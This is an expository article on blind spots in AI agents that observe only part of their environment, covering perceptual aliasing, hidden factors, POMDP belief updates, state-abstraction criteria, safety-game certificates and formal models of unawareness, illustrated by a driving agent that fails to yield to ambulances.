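# Blind Spots in Agents That Observe Only a Few Variables

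## What it means for an agent to observe only part of its environment

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that repeatedly takes in information about its surroundings and chooses an action. Driving systems, warehouse robots and programs that edit files on a computer are all examples. None of them receives complete information. A driving system has camera images and a speed reading, but no data on whether there is ice on the next bridge or what the cyclist ahead is about to do. The missing information usually makes little difference, but sometimes a variable the agent does not receive determines whether its action is safe. Researchers in machine learning, robotics and safety engineering have studied this situation, under several names, since at least the early 1990s.

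### A driving agent and an ambulance

*Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a driving agent that learns to steer, turn and stop in a simulator, where practice costs little and crashes hurt nobody. The simulator contains no ambulances or fire trucks. When an ambulance approaches the agent on a real road, it continues at normal speed when it should pull over and stop.

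The state is everything about the environment that affects what happens next and how good or bad the outcome is. Here that includes the position and speed of every vehicle, the traffic lights, the road surface, and whether one of the vehicles is an ambulance on a call. The observation is the part of the state, possibly distorted, that reaches the agent. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it has observed.

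The agent acquires its policy by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a reward, a number that scores the result of each action. After each action, the agent receives only this number and its next observation. *Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field by Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, points out that the agent is not told which action would have been best in the long run. In a simulator without ambulances, driving on at the speed limit earns a good score every time. The resulting policy may be the best possible one for the simulator and still be wrong for real roads, which have ambulances.

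This agent receives the same observation whether or not there is an ambulance on the road. This is called aliasing, which occurs when two or more different states produce the same observation. The ambulance is the hidden factor, a variable that affects outcomes but that the agent does not observe. Ramakrishnan and colleagues stress that more practice in the simulator cannot help, because the two states require different actions and the agent cannot tell them apart.

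An agent can sometimes reach its goal despite aliasing. The survey by Kaelbling and colleagues describes an agent trying to get from an office to a printer. When it leaves the office, it is likely to end up in one of two places that both look like "hall", and the printer lies in a different direction from each. If the agent always moves in the same direction when it sees "hall", it needs infinitely many steps on average. Without memory, its best strategy is to choose at random, going east about 60 percent of the time and west about 40 percent. An agent that keeps a record of its earlier moves and observations can do better still, since the record may show which hall it is in. But memory helps only where the past observations differ, so it cannot reveal an ambulance that has left no trace in anything the agent has received.

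Aliasing is not always a fault. A driving agent can safely treat a red parked car and a blue one alike, and designers merge such states on purpose, which is called state abstraction. *Self-Certification of Representation Adequacy* (2026) notes that Jong and Stone were already looking in 2005 for variables an agent can ignore while still behaving optimally.

A blind spot is an observation at which the agent's chosen action is unacceptable in at least one of the states that produce that observation. This is in substance the formal definition that Ramakrishnan and colleagues give. Whether an observation is a blind spot therefore depends on the agent's policy. A delivery cart that moves slowly and stops at the lightest touch may confuse as many states as the car does and have far fewer blind spots. One bad state is enough to make an observation a blind spot, however rare that state is. The definition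 doesn't specify how often the state occurs or how much harm follows, so these have to be determined separately.

Simulators have improved since 2018. Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short test routes in the open driving simulator CARLA, now includes a scenario in which the car must yield to an emergency vehicle. But the distinction between emergency vehicles and other cars can still be lost in the training labels. *SIREN-Bench* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) generated seven kinds of encounter with emergency vehicles, but had to label every vehicle, including the ambulance, as a car because CARLA has no finer category for its detection labels. Training a detector only on those labels would not reward it for distinguishing an ambulance from a hatchback, even when the ambulance is in plain view.

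### Known unknowns and unknown unknowns

Suppose the engineers add a variable to the agent's model of the world for whether an emergency vehicle is approaching. The agent may still be unable to observe this variable, but it can now be uncertain about it, and that changes what the agent can do. A hidden factor is a known unknown if the agent's model includes it and an unknown unknown if the model does not, regardless of how confident the agent is.

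Gansch and Adee (2023), in *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, illustrate the difference with a model of two planets as point masses that attract each other by Newton's laws. If the real planets are lumpy, the predictions will be somewhat off, but the modeler can know this and reduce the error by measuring the lumps. If a third planet is missing from the model, the predictions fail because of something the model cannot represent, and the only fix is to rebuild the model. Gansch and Adee concede that the distinction is less clear in practice. Their rule of thumb is to ask whether the model is inaccurate or incorrect.

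They are writing about the models that developers hold, but whether something is an unknown unknown depends on whose model is meant. Every engineer has heard of ambulances, but an ambulance is still an unknown unknown to an agent whose model lacks them.

In *Knowing Isn't Understanding*, a position paper about AI assistants that take the initiative, Kaur, Lyu and Shah (2026) argue that current systems reduce ignorance to uncertainty over variables they already represent. If a relevant dimension is missing, the agent gets no warning, and low uncertainty shows only that it is confident within a poor model. The paper supports this with argument rather than measurement, but the driving agent illustrates the problem. It could report a 99 percent chance that the lane ahead is clear, be right 99 times in 100, and still be blocking the ambulance behind it.

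*When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns* (Zhu and Yang, 2025) uses "unknown unknown" in a slightly different sense, to mean a state the agent was unaware of until it arrived there. That agent notices that the state is new, whereas the driving agent does not, because the new state gives it a familiar observation.

### Acting on a belief

The standard mathematical model of acting on incomplete observations is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It consists of a list of possible states, a list of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, the rewards, a list of possible observations, and the probability of each observation given the state and the last action. "Markov" means that the current state and action determine the probability of each possible next state, so once the state is known, earlier history doesn't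 improve the prediction.

The agent does not know the state, so it keeps a belief state, which gives the probability of each possible state, and revises it after each action and observation. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) gives an example with four squares in a row. The third square is the goal, and the other three look identical. A move goes in the intended direction nine times in ten and in the opposite direction otherwise. If the end of the row blocks the move, the agent stays put. The agent is equally likely to start in any of the three identical-looking squares, and it moves east twice without finding the goal.

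| | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 (goal) | Square 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0% | 33.3% |
| After one move east, no goal | 10% | 45% | 0% | 45% |
| After a second move east, no goal | 10% | 16.4% | 0% | 73.6% |

The agent has observed the same thing throughout, yet its belief has shifted heavily toward square 4. A move east from square 2 would probably have reached the goal, so the failure to reach it makes it less likely that the agent was in square 2. That failure is consistent with having been in square 4, because the agent cannot move any further east from there.

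The same arithmetic would work for a driving agent whose model includes ambulances. Suppose the model gives a 1 in 1,000 chance that an ambulance is nearby, and cars ahead pull aside 50 times as often when one is near as when none is. (Zhu and colleagues built their simulated encounters around responses of this sort, with traffic braking, changing lanes or opening a corridor.) When the cars ahead pull aside, the probability of an ambulance nearby rises to just under 5 percent. That is still small, but given the harm of blocking an ambulance, it may well be enough to justify slowing down and checking behind. The POMDP needs no special mechanism for such checks, because an action's value already includes the value of the information it brings.

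All this assumes, as Kaelbling and colleagues state at the start of their 1998 paper, that the planner begins with "a complete and correct model" of how the world behaves. Updating a belief redistributes probability among the states in that model but never adds a new one. An agent whose model has no ambulances will find another explanation for why the cars are pulling aside, or attribute it to chance.

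### Why designers leave variables out

Cost is the most obvious reason an agent observes only part of its environment, since six cameras cost more than one. Even an expensive sensor covers only some properties. Ramakrishnan and colleagues note that lidar, which measures distance with laser light, records shape but not color. A camera would add color, but it doesn't record three-dimensional shape.

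The need for training data also limits how many variables an agent can observe. Each added yes-or-no variable doubles the number of situations the agent could meet, so ten variables give 1,024 combinations and twenty give more than a million. An agent that must try actions in each combination soon runs out of trials, and some trials are dangerous on real roads or with real patients.

Privacy concerns can limit what an agent observes in homes and hospitals. A family may accept a motion sensor in an elderly parent's bedroom but refuse a camera. The sensor returns the same reading whether the parent is asleep in bed or unconscious on the floor.

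Designers also cut variables to remove distractions, because a learner can come to rely on details that happened to accompany the right action in training. In *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?*, Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues (2026) found that their simulated car drove better when they compressed the scene representation passed to its planner.

However, some omissions are unplanned. When a neural network learns its own internal summary of the camera images, no engineer chooses what the summary keeps, and nobody may notice what is missing.

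### Four ways a decisive factor goes missing

A car can fail to make way for an ambulance for quite different reasons, which need quite different fixes, but the failure looks much the same to a bystander.

An agent may never measure a factor that matters to its decision. *Judge, Then Drive* (2026) presents a driving agent that uses only front-view input, and lists yielding to emergency vehicles among the agent's failure cases because it cannot see an ambulance coming up from behind. The behavior of other traffic may sometimes hint at the ambulance, but better reasoning about the front view will not make it visible, so the direct remedy is to add a sensor that covers the rear.

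A sensor may also measure the factor but have degraded. For example, a working rear camera might reveal an approaching ambulance 99 times in 100, so an image of an empty road should lower the odds of an ambulance by a factor of about a hundred. If the camera has frozen on an old image of an empty road, that image gives no information about whether an ambulance is approaching now, but an agent that still trusts the original figure will lower the odds just as much. Its estimate will be far too low, even though its list of states is complete, because its model of the sensor is out of date. Testing the sensor or comparing it with a second one can reveal the fault.

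Sometimes the information is available and the agent never looks it up. A dispatch center might publish the routes of ambulances on call, and a driving agent might have access to the feed but never query it. This can easily happen with software agents, because most of what they could observe is in files and records that they must choose to open. The fault is in the agent's policy, which assigns too little value to looking, so fixing it doesn't require a new sensor.

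Finally, the agent may observe the factor but disregard it. The factor is then not strictly hidden, and the observations are not aliased, but the policy responds as if they were, so the blind spot remains. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, 2026) measured something close to this in agents built on language models. In over 90 percent of attempts at AppWorld tasks, the agents saw documentation saying that a certain command returned the complete solution, but they used the command in fewer than 7 percent. On Terminal-Bench tasks, they came across solutions in 79 to 81 percent of runs and used them in 37 to 50 percent. These figures show that a fact an agent observes may not affect what it does. Since the agents found solutions rather than hazards, the figures do not show how often an agent would ignore a warning.

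Human-factors research has a comparable list for people. *Situation awareness errors in anesthesia and critical care in 200 cases* uses the psychologist Mica Endsley's scheme, which distinguishes data that was unavailable, hard to detect, not monitored or misperceived. Errors of comprehension, such as relying too much on default values, form a separate category. The two lists match only loosely, particularly for degraded sensors, since an obstructed view is not quite the same as a faulty instrument.

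Telling the causes apart usually requires looking inside the system. Holtz and colleagues attribute one earlier agent's failure to yield to emergency vehicles to a lack of all-round cameras, and another's to too little training data. Their own agent had six cameras covering all sides of the car. When trained on the smaller dataset, it did not yield to an emergency vehicle approaching fast from behind. With the same cameras and more training routes, it learned to merge out of the way.

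Reports from public roads rarely allow that kind of comparison. The US vehicle-safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), told developers of driverless cars in a July 8 letter that their vehicles had blocked the paths of ambulances, driven into active emergency scenes, and failed to respond to flashing lights, flares and smoke. It added that such scenes are not rare "edge cases". The letter does not give a technical cause for any of the incidents. A car that fails to respond to a flashing light could have a poor camera, a dirty camera, or a good camera whose signal its policy never learned to use.

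## Theory: what an agent cannot learn from variables it does not observe

The driving agent cannot learn to make way for ambulances by practicing more in the simulator, and a short argument extends this result to every agent and every learning method.

1. A policy chooses an action from what the agent has received so far: its observations, the record of its own actions, and perhaps some random numbers.
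2. Suppose two states produce the same observations with the same probabilities, whatever the agent has done beforehand. Any given record is then equally likely in both.
3. The policy therefore takes each action with the same probability in both states.
4. Suppose one state calls for proceeding and the other for stopping. An agent that proceeds with probability p wrongly stops with probability 1 − p where it should go, and wrongly goes with probability p where it should stop.

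The two error rates add up to 1 for any value of p. Training can change p, which trades one kind of error for the other, but only observations that differ between hazardous and safe cases can lower the sum. If a warning light comes on in 30 percent of hazardous cases and 10 percent of safe ones, an agent that stops whenever the light is on misses 70 percent of the hazards and stops needlessly in 10 percent of the safe cases. The sum is then 0.8, which is the lowest possible using that light alone. The same limit applies to any alarm that uses only the agent's own observations.

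More data can still show that a hidden state exists. Ramakrishnan and colleagues used an oracle, a person or better-equipped system that sees the hidden factor, to label the agent's actions as acceptable or unacceptable. One "unacceptable" label proves that an observation is a blind spot, but an observation with only "acceptable" labels could still be one, however many it has, because the data may not yet include a state that looks the same to the agent and requires a different action.

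### A hazard present once in 10,000 decisions

Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. An agent makes the same decision over and over. Each time there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that a hazard is present, independently of what happened before, and nothing the agent observes indicates it. Proceeding earns 1 if the hazard is absent and loses 1,000 if it is present. Stopping earns 0 either way. If q is the probability of the hazard, proceeding earns on average

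(1 − q) × 1 − q × 1,000 = 1 − 1,001q

With q at 1 in 10,000, always proceeding earns an average of 0.8999 per decision. Always stopping earns 0, and proceeding at random some fraction of the time earns that fraction of 0.8999, so an agent that can't see the hazard does best by always proceeding. An agent that could see it would stop about once in 10,000 decisions and average 0.9999. Not seeing the hazard therefore lowers the average by 0.1 per decision, so a perfect sensor is worth at most 0.1 per decision.

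Stopping is worthwhile only if q exceeds 1/1,001, about ten times the actual rate. A clue should therefore change the agent's decision only if it is at least about ten times as common when the hazard is present as when it is absent. The warning light described above is only three times as common, so the agent should ignore it.

Testing will probably not reveal the hazard. The chance that 1,000 independent test runs all miss it is 0.9999 to the power of 1,000, or about 90 percent. If they all miss it, the test team will have 1,000 successes and a perfect average of 1. Over a million decisions in service, the agent would meet the hazard about 100 times. It would earn 999,900 and lose 100,000, which is still a net gain of 899,900.

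Whether that is a good result depends on the loss assigned to each disaster, here 1,000. If each disaster kills someone, most operators would say that figure is too low, and at 20,000 the best blind policy is to always stop. Someone has to choose the loss before the calculation can find the best policy for it.

The best blind policy can thus have a blind spot. Whether any blind policy avoids one depends on how strictly "acceptable" is defined. In their experiments, Ramakrishnan and colleagues counted an action as acceptable if its value was within a set margin of the best action's value in that state. With a margin of 1 or more, always stopping has no blind spot in this example, because its value is never more than 1 below the best action's. With a smaller margin, stopping is unacceptable when the hazard is absent and proceeding is unacceptable when it is present, so every blind policy has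 a blind spot.

An agent that knows these odds and an agent whose model doesn't contain the hazard both proceed every time, and their records look the same. The informed agent expects to average 0.8999, and the uninformed agent expects 1. Even without a clue that the hazard is present, the informed agent would give up as much as 0.1 per decision to check for it first. If it sees a clue that is 20 times as common when the hazard is present, it raises the hazard's probability to about 1 in 500 and stops, because proceeding would now lose about 1 on average. The uninformed agent has no probability to raise, so it proceeds despite the clue and places no value on checking.

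### Aliasing can also disrupt learning

In the hazard example, the agent at least settles on the best policy available to it. Perceptual aliasing, in which different situations look the same to the agent, can prevent even that. Whitehead and Ballard (1991) introduced the term in *Learning to Perceive and Act by Trial and Error*, while working on a simulated robot that picks up and stacks colored blocks. To keep the learning problem small, they let the robot register detailed features of only two blocks of its choice at a time, so different arrangements of blocks could look the same to it. They point out that such a robot can't solve a task in which one decision depends on three blocks, and that adding a third slot would only raise the limit to three.

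Some later work uses the term only for harmful cases. *Reinforcement Learning with Perceptual Aliasing* defines it as occurring when situations that look alike require different responses. Its example is a robot that sees only forward but should back up if a battery charger is behind it. Whitehead and Ballard's broader definition is useful because aliasing caused trouble in their work even when the situations that looked alike required the same response.

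They demonstrate this with a chain of eight positions. The goal is at the right-hand end, and the other positions are numbered 0 to 6 from left to right. The agent can move left or right, and it earns 5,000 on reaching the goal. Each step of delay reduces the value of the reward by a fifth, so position 5 is worth 4,000 and position 2 is worth 2,048. Moving right is always correct. The agent learns by Q-learning, a standard method that keeps an estimate of how much each action is worth in each position. It updates the estimate from the reward it has just received and the estimated value of the position where it lands.

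Whitehead and Ballard then made positions 2 and 5 look identical. The agent now keeps one estimate for both, which lies between their true values, say at 3,000. Position 4 leads to position 5, so the agent values position 4 at four-fifths of 3,000, or 2,400. At position 3, it can step right to position 4, which it values at 2,400, or left to position 2, which it values at 3,000. It steps left, away from the goal. As it moves back and forth between positions 2 and 3, it rarely reaches position 5, so the shared estimate falls until moving right looks better again. The agent then heads toward the goal, visits position 5 more often, and the estimate rises again. Whitehead and Ballard found that an agent started on the best policy moved away from it and never settled.

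Their remedy was to have the robot shift its attention four times before each physical action, collecting several views of the same scene. The learning rule lowered a view's value whenever that value exceeded what the robot then obtained, because a view shared by good and bad situations will sooner or later be overvalued. They state that the method works only if the environment is deterministic and every situation has at least one view that represents it properly. Extra views therefore do not help if none of them shows the hidden factor.

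### What memory can and cannot add

An agent that can't make another observation may still be able to use what it remembers. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994), in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, worked out how much reward an agent can lose by choosing from its current observation alone. Their main example has two actions and two states that look the same to the agent. In each state, one action gives a reward of R and moves the agent to the other state, while the other action gives −R and leaves the agent where it is. The action that gives R in one state gives −R in the other.

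The table gives the results for R = 10 and a discount factor of 0.9, so each step of delay reduces a payoff by a tenth.

| Policy | Total discounted payoff |
|---|---|
| Sees the state and always takes the paying action | 100 |
| Always takes the same action, at best | −80 |
| Chooses between the actions by a fair coin toss | 0 |
| Alternates between the two actions, at worst | 80 |

An agent that always takes the same action is rewarded at most once and then loses 10 at every step. An agent that chooses by coin toss averages zero. All the gaps grow in proportion to R, so there is no upper limit on how much reward an agent can lose by confusing just two states. Singh and colleagues conclude that the usual learning algorithms "do not degrade gracefully" as more of the state becomes hidden.

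Alternating recovers most of the loss and requires the agent to remember only its previous action. If the first action is wrong, the agent stays where it is and the next action is right. After that, each action moves the agent to a state where its next action is rewarded. The agent still observes nothing that tells the states apart, but its own actions have matched its choices to the state.

These are worst cases, and *Learning Policies with External Memory* reports that policies without memory do fairly well in many partially observable problems. Finding a good one is difficult, though. The same paper cites Michael Littman's proof that finding the best such policy is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast on every large problem.

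In the 1-in-10,000 example, memory does not help because the hazard occurs independently at each decision. An agent with a perfect record of a million earlier decisions would still put the chance of a hazard at 1 in 10,000.

Memory helps if the hazard persists. Suppose a delivery robot crosses a bridge 100 times a night, and the bridge is icy on one night in 10,000. A million crossings still include about 100 on ice, and an agent without memory has an accident on all of them. An agent that remembers its first accident can stop for the rest of the night and avoid the others. But it has to survive the first accident and register what happened, and its memory could not have prevented that accident.

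An agent's actions also influence which states it meets, so any estimate of how common a hazard is depends on how the agent behaves. Singh and colleagues define the value of an observation as the average value of the states behind it, weighted by how often each state occurs when the agent gets that observation. Changing the policy changes both these frequencies and the values of the states. In a fully observed environment, Q-learning finds the best policy however the agent behaves while learning, provided it keeps trying every action in every state. Singh and colleagues state that no algorithm can keep this advantage when part of the state is hidden.

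Suppose the figure of 1 in 10,000 comes from data collected by careful human drivers who stayed off the roads where ice forms. An agent that takes those roads might meet the hazard once in 500 decisions. Proceeding would then lose about 1 per decision on average, even though the figure was correct for those drivers.

### Which states a designer can merge

Designers who use state abstraction need to know which states they can safely merge. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, by Walsh, Li and Littman, summarizes five criteria for this that the three researchers set out in 2006. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a POMDP in which the agent sees the whole state.) The criteria use an action's value in a state, which is the expected total discounted reward from taking that action and then following a given policy.

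| What states must share before a designer merges them | Is the best policy for the merged model also best in the original? | What happens to Q-learning on the merged states |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rewards and chances of reaching each merged group | Yes | Finds a best policy |
| The value of every action under every policy | Yes | Finds a best policy |
| The value of every action under the best policy | Yes | Finds a best policy |
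| The best action and its value | Yes | May never settle, but its estimates still give a best policy |
| The best action only | Not always | Can settle on a worse policy |

Surprisingly, merging two states that have the same best action can be unsafe (bottom row). Positions 2 and 5 in Whitehead and Ballard's chain have the same best action but very different values, and merging them sent the agent the wrong way. A designer who asks only whether the agent should act the same way in both states is using this unsafe criterion.

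Walsh and colleagues tested three of the criteria on a small grid world with four variables: two coordinates, a color and a counter. Requiring the same values for all actions kept both coordinates and the color. Requiring the same best action and value kept the two coordinates. Requiring only the same best action kept just the horizontal coordinate, and planning with that variable alone gave a suboptimal policy.

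They use these criteria to choose variables for new tasks. Their procedure solves a sample of related tasks and keeps every variable that mattered in any of them. They warn that the selection may be inadequate if the sample is small or the new task is rare. A hazard that matters in 1 task out of 10,000 has about a 90 percent chance of being absent from a sample of 1,000, and the procedure would then discard the variable that indicates it.

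Real states rarely match exactly. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, a revision of a 2016 conference paper, therefore asked what happens when a designer merges states that are merely similar. Let ε be the largest difference that the designer allows between the values of the same action in two merged states, assuming the best policy afterwards. Let γ be the discount factor, and scale all rewards to lie between 0 and 1. Abel and colleagues prove that the best policy for the merged model then loses at most

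2ε / (1 − γ)²

compared with the best policy for the original problem, whatever state the agent starts in.

In the proof, merging introduces an error of up to ε at each step, and the discounted sum of these errors is at most ε/(1 − γ). The merged model may therefore overrate the action it favors by that much and underrate the best action by the same amount, so a single choice loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ). The agent can lose this much again at every later step, and the discounted sum of these losses is at most 2ε/(1 − γ)².

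No reward exceeds 1, so no policy can collect more than 1/(1 − γ) in total. The agent can't lose more than that, and Abel and colleagues call the bound meaningless once it reaches that figure. The bound is informative only if ε is below (1 − γ)/2, which is 0.025 at the discount factor of 0.95 that they used in their experiments.

In the hazard example, proceeding is worth 1,001 more when the hazard is absent than when it is present. The next decision carries the same risk in either case, so future rewards don't add to the difference. Rewards run from −1,000 to 1, and rescaling them to run from 0 to 1 makes ε equal to 1. The bound becomes 2/(1 − γ)², which exceeds the largest possible loss, 1/(1 − γ), for every discount factor, so the theorem guarantees nothing about merging these two states. If their action values had differed by only 10 on the original scale, ε would be about 0.01, and with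 a discount factor of 0.9 the guaranteed maximum loss would be about 2 out of a possible 10.

The merged policy can still do well on average without the guarantee. Because the hazard is rare, always proceeding loses an average of only 0.1 per decision. But the theorem covers every starting state, including the one with the hazard, where proceeding yields 1,000 less than stopping.

The result of merging also depends on how the designer weights the original states. With weights of 0.9999 and 0.0001, proceeding is worth 0.8999 in the merged model, and the agent always proceeds. With equal weights, which Abel and colleagues used in their experiments, proceeding would be worth −499.5 here, and the agent would never move.

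Their experiments show that performance can drop suddenly as ε increases. In a simulated taxi task, where the agent earns a reward only for delivering its passengers, performance held up until ε was a little over 0.02 and then dropped sharply. Abel and colleagues attribute the drop to losing information that the agent needed to reach the goal at all. In a randomly generated environment with many nearly equivalent policies, performance declined smoothly. A designer who merges a few states and sees no harm cannot tell from that alone whether merging more will reduce performance gradually or suddenly.

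Calculating ε also requires knowing how much each action is worth in each of the states being merged. Abel and colleagues built every merged model in their experiments by first solving the full problem. A designer can't calculate ε for a variable that nobody has thought of, because these values are unknown.

### Guarantees when the model names the hidden variables

If the designers know what the agent can't see, they can sometimes prove that it will stay safe anyway. *Solving Partially Observable Safety Games via Symbolic Memory Abstractions* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2027) treats the problem as a game between a controller and its environment. The designers list all the variables, mark which ones the controller observes, and specify which changes are possible after each action. At every step the controller acts, and the environment then picks any outcome that the rules allow. Outcomes have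 no probabilities, and the controller wins only if no possible sequence of them leads to an unsafe state.

This standard is much stricter than requiring a good average. In the 1-in-10,000 example, the environment could produce the hazard at any step, so the agent can win only by never proceeding. To be certain of avoiding the hazard, it gives up the entire average gain of 0.8999 per decision. If the designers also required the agent to proceed at least once, no strategy would win.

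Pan and colleagues give an example in which the controller can do better. A robot flies toward a wall with two openings, one at altitudes between 0 and 1 and the other between 2 and 3. It starts at an unknown altitude between 0 and 6. At each step it advances one unit and can climb or descend by up to one unit. Six steps before the wall, it passes a beacon that gives a single altitude reading. The reading is exactly 1 too high or 1 too low, and the robot never finds out which. A reading of 1.5 could mean an altitude of 0.5 or 2.5.

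After the beacon, the robot's observations contain nothing about altitude, so a robot without memory can't be sure of getting through. A robot that remembers the reading can make sure of it by adding each climb, subtracting each descent, and steering until the number is 1.5. If the beacon read too high, the robot is now at 0.5 and passes through the lower opening. If the beacon read too low, it is at 2.5 and passes through the upper one. Six steps are enough to bring the number to 1.5 from any possible reading.

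The robot never discovers the hidden variable. It behaves identically in both cases, as the indistinguishability argument requires, but it has steered to a point where that behavior is safe in both. Its memory must be precise enough for this. If it remembered only that its altitude was within 1 of the adjusted reading, it could not rule out an altitude of 1.5, where there is solid wall.

To prove that a strategy like this always works, Pan and colleagues use what they call an epistemic certificate. It specifies which states are possible for each content of the controller's memory, and which memory contents count as winning. Three conditions must hold:

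- The initial memory is winning and covers every possible starting state.
- Every state that is possible under a winning memory is safe.
- After the controller's chosen action, whatever the environment does, the updated memory covers the new state and is again winning.

If the controller starts safe and each step preserves these properties, it stays safe forever.

The older approach was to track every set of states that could still be possible. The number of such sets grows exponentially with the number of states, so 20 states give more than a million sets, and a continuous quantity such as altitude can give infinitely many. Pan and colleagues' program, Verena, instead looks for a compact summary of what the controller needs to remember, such as the adjusted beacon reading, and then searches for a strategy based on that summary. They tested it on 30 problems in drone altitude control, spacecraft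 descent, robot navigation and network traffic control. It solved 29 by finding a winning strategy or proving that none exists, with a median time of 15.6 seconds.

Every such proof covers only the variables and possible changes that the designers wrote down. In the beacon example, they allowed for a reading that is 1 too high or 1 too low. If a technician repairs the beacon so that it reads correctly, the robot will steer to a true altitude of 1.5 and hit the wall halfway between the two openings.

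## Theory: agents that are unaware of what they are missing

Pan and colleagues' robot hits the wall because its model lists two possible beacon errors but not the possibility of a correct reading. Adding probabilities would not have helped. If the robot had given each error a 50 percent chance, a correct reading would have had a probability of zero. Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising beliefs, only redistributes probability among the listed possibilities, so it can lower a probability to zero but can't raise one from zero. Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, describe this as a universe that shrinks with each discovery, although in ordinary experience discoveries make it larger.

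An engineer can correct a probability of zero by changing one number, for example to 1 in 10,000. Adding a missing possibility takes more work, because someone has to specify the state itself, what the agent would observe there, where each action leads and what it is worth.

### Why standard models leave no room for unawareness

Economists faced the same problem with contracts. Someone who hires a builder may not foresee that city regulations forbid the planned driveway, so the contract has no clause for that case. *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) asks whether the usual models of knowledge can describe such a person. These models have a fixed list of states. An event is a set of states, and a person knows an event if it holds in every state the person considers possible.

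They begin with Dr. Watson, in a variation on a Sherlock Holmes story. The dog barks if a man breaks in, and the cat howls if a dog does, so a silent night means that nobody came. Watson hears nothing but misses the significance, and still thinks that a man, a dog or nobody may have come. He seems to be unaware of the possibility of a human intruder, which he would otherwise have ruled out. But in the model this happens only on silent nights, so "Watson is unaware of a human intruder" and "nobody came" are the same set of states. Since Watson is aware that nobody may have come, the model also makes him aware that he may be unaware of a human intruder, which is absurd.

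Dekel and colleagues show that the trouble is general. They ask three things of unawareness:

- Someone who is unaware of an event does not know that it has happened, and does not know that they do not know.
- Nobody knows that they are unaware of a particular event.
- Someone who is unaware of an event is also unaware of being unaware of it.

In the usual models, every agent also knows whatever is true in every state. To see the contradiction, let W stand for "the agent is unaware of ambulances".

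1. Suppose W is true in some state.
2. The agent is then unaware of W too, because unawareness extends to itself.
3. Someone who is unaware of W does not know that they do not know W. So the agent does not know the statement "the agent does not know W".
4. Nobody can know W, so "the agent does not know W" holds in every state.
5. The agent knows whatever holds in every state, so it does know that statement, which contradicts step 3.

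W is therefore false everywhere. The same argument works for any event, so the agent cannot be unaware of anything. If we instead assume only that agents know whatever follows from what they know, an agent that is unaware of even one event knows nothing at all, because any fact it knew would imply the statement in step 3.

Dekel and colleagues trace the problem to using a single list of states to describe both how the world might be and how the agent thinks it might be. They sketch a solution with two lists, one for the engineers and one for the agent. "An ambulance is near" is true or false in every state on the engineers' list, but it is neither on the agent's list because the agent's states do not mention ambulances. All three requirements can then hold together. Logicians still dispute how widely the original result applies, and some hold that standard models can represent other kinds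 of awareness.

A POMDP normally uses a single list in both ways, so it can represent a known unknown but not an unknown unknown. The three requirements allow an agent to know that its list is incomplete, but not which item is missing.

### Revising beliefs after a discovery

Suppose the driving agent's model contains three explanations for why traffic ahead has slowed, and the agent then learns that ambulances exist. Karni and Vierø, whose working paper appeared in the *American Economic Review* in 2013, propose that the agent should lower the probabilities of the old explanations while keeping the ratios between them the same. They call this "reverse Bayesianism".

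| Why traffic has slowed | Before | After, if an ambulance gets 5% | After, if an ambulance gets 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congestion | 60% | 57% | 48% |
| Roadworks | 30% | 28.5% | 24% |
| Broken-down car | 10% | 9.5% | 8% |
| Ambulance | Not in the model | 5% | 20% |

Congestion remains twice as likely as roadworks and six times as likely as a broken-down car. Karni and Vierø derive the rule from choices between bets. If two bets pay the same whenever the newly discovered possibility occurs, the discovery should not change which one the agent prefers. Together with the usual axioms of expected utility and a fixed attitude to risk, this condition is equivalent to preserving the ratios.

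The rule does not determine whether the ambulance should get 5 percent or 20. Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesian theory does not explain where the starting probabilities come from either. That is a fair defense of a theory of consistent belief, but a safety engineer still lacks the most important number. With the payoffs used earlier, where proceeding earns 1 or loses 1,000, the agent should stop once the hazard's probability exceeds 1 in 1,001. A newly discovered hazard could get 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100 without changing any ratio, but the agent should proceed in the first case and stop in the second.

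Preserving the ratios can also be wrong, because a discovery can affect one old belief more than another. Steele and Stefánsson's *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* describes the general Bayesian maxim as leaving alone any belief that the learning does not directly affect. Suppose the agent arrived at 10 percent for broken-down cars by counting the times when traffic slowed and squeezed to one side, but ambulances really caused half of those. Broken-down cars should then fall to 5 percent and congestion should stay at 60, whereas the proportional rule would lower them to 9.5 and 57.

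Mahtani raised counterexamples to the rule in 2021. In *Awareness revision and belief extension*, Roussos (2024) responds by separating two stages. The agent first revises its set of possibilities, then extends its beliefs to the revised set. Roussos argues that we need a theory of the first stage before we can settle the second. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) generalized the rule so that a discovery can rule out states the agent used to think possible.

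### Searching for actions the agent doesn't know it has

An agent that suspects its list is incomplete can look for what is missing. In *MDPs with Unawareness*, Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2010) give the agent a special "explore" action, which leaves the state unchanged but may reveal an action the agent did not know it could take. One of their examples is a first-time video-game player who knows about the arrow keys but does not know that eye movements also count.

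The discovery probability, D(j, t), is the chance that the t-th attempt succeeds, given that j actions remain undiscovered and all earlier attempts in that state have failed. It may rise with t, as when someone feeling for the power button on a new phone rules out one spot after another. It may also fall, as when a mathematician searching for a proof begins to doubt that there is one.

How fast it falls determines whether the search can succeed. The table shows the chance that an agent with one action left to discover still hasn't found it.

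| Attempts so far | Discovery probability 1/(t + 1) | Discovery probability 1/(t + 1)² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 75% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 54.5% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 50.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 50.05% |

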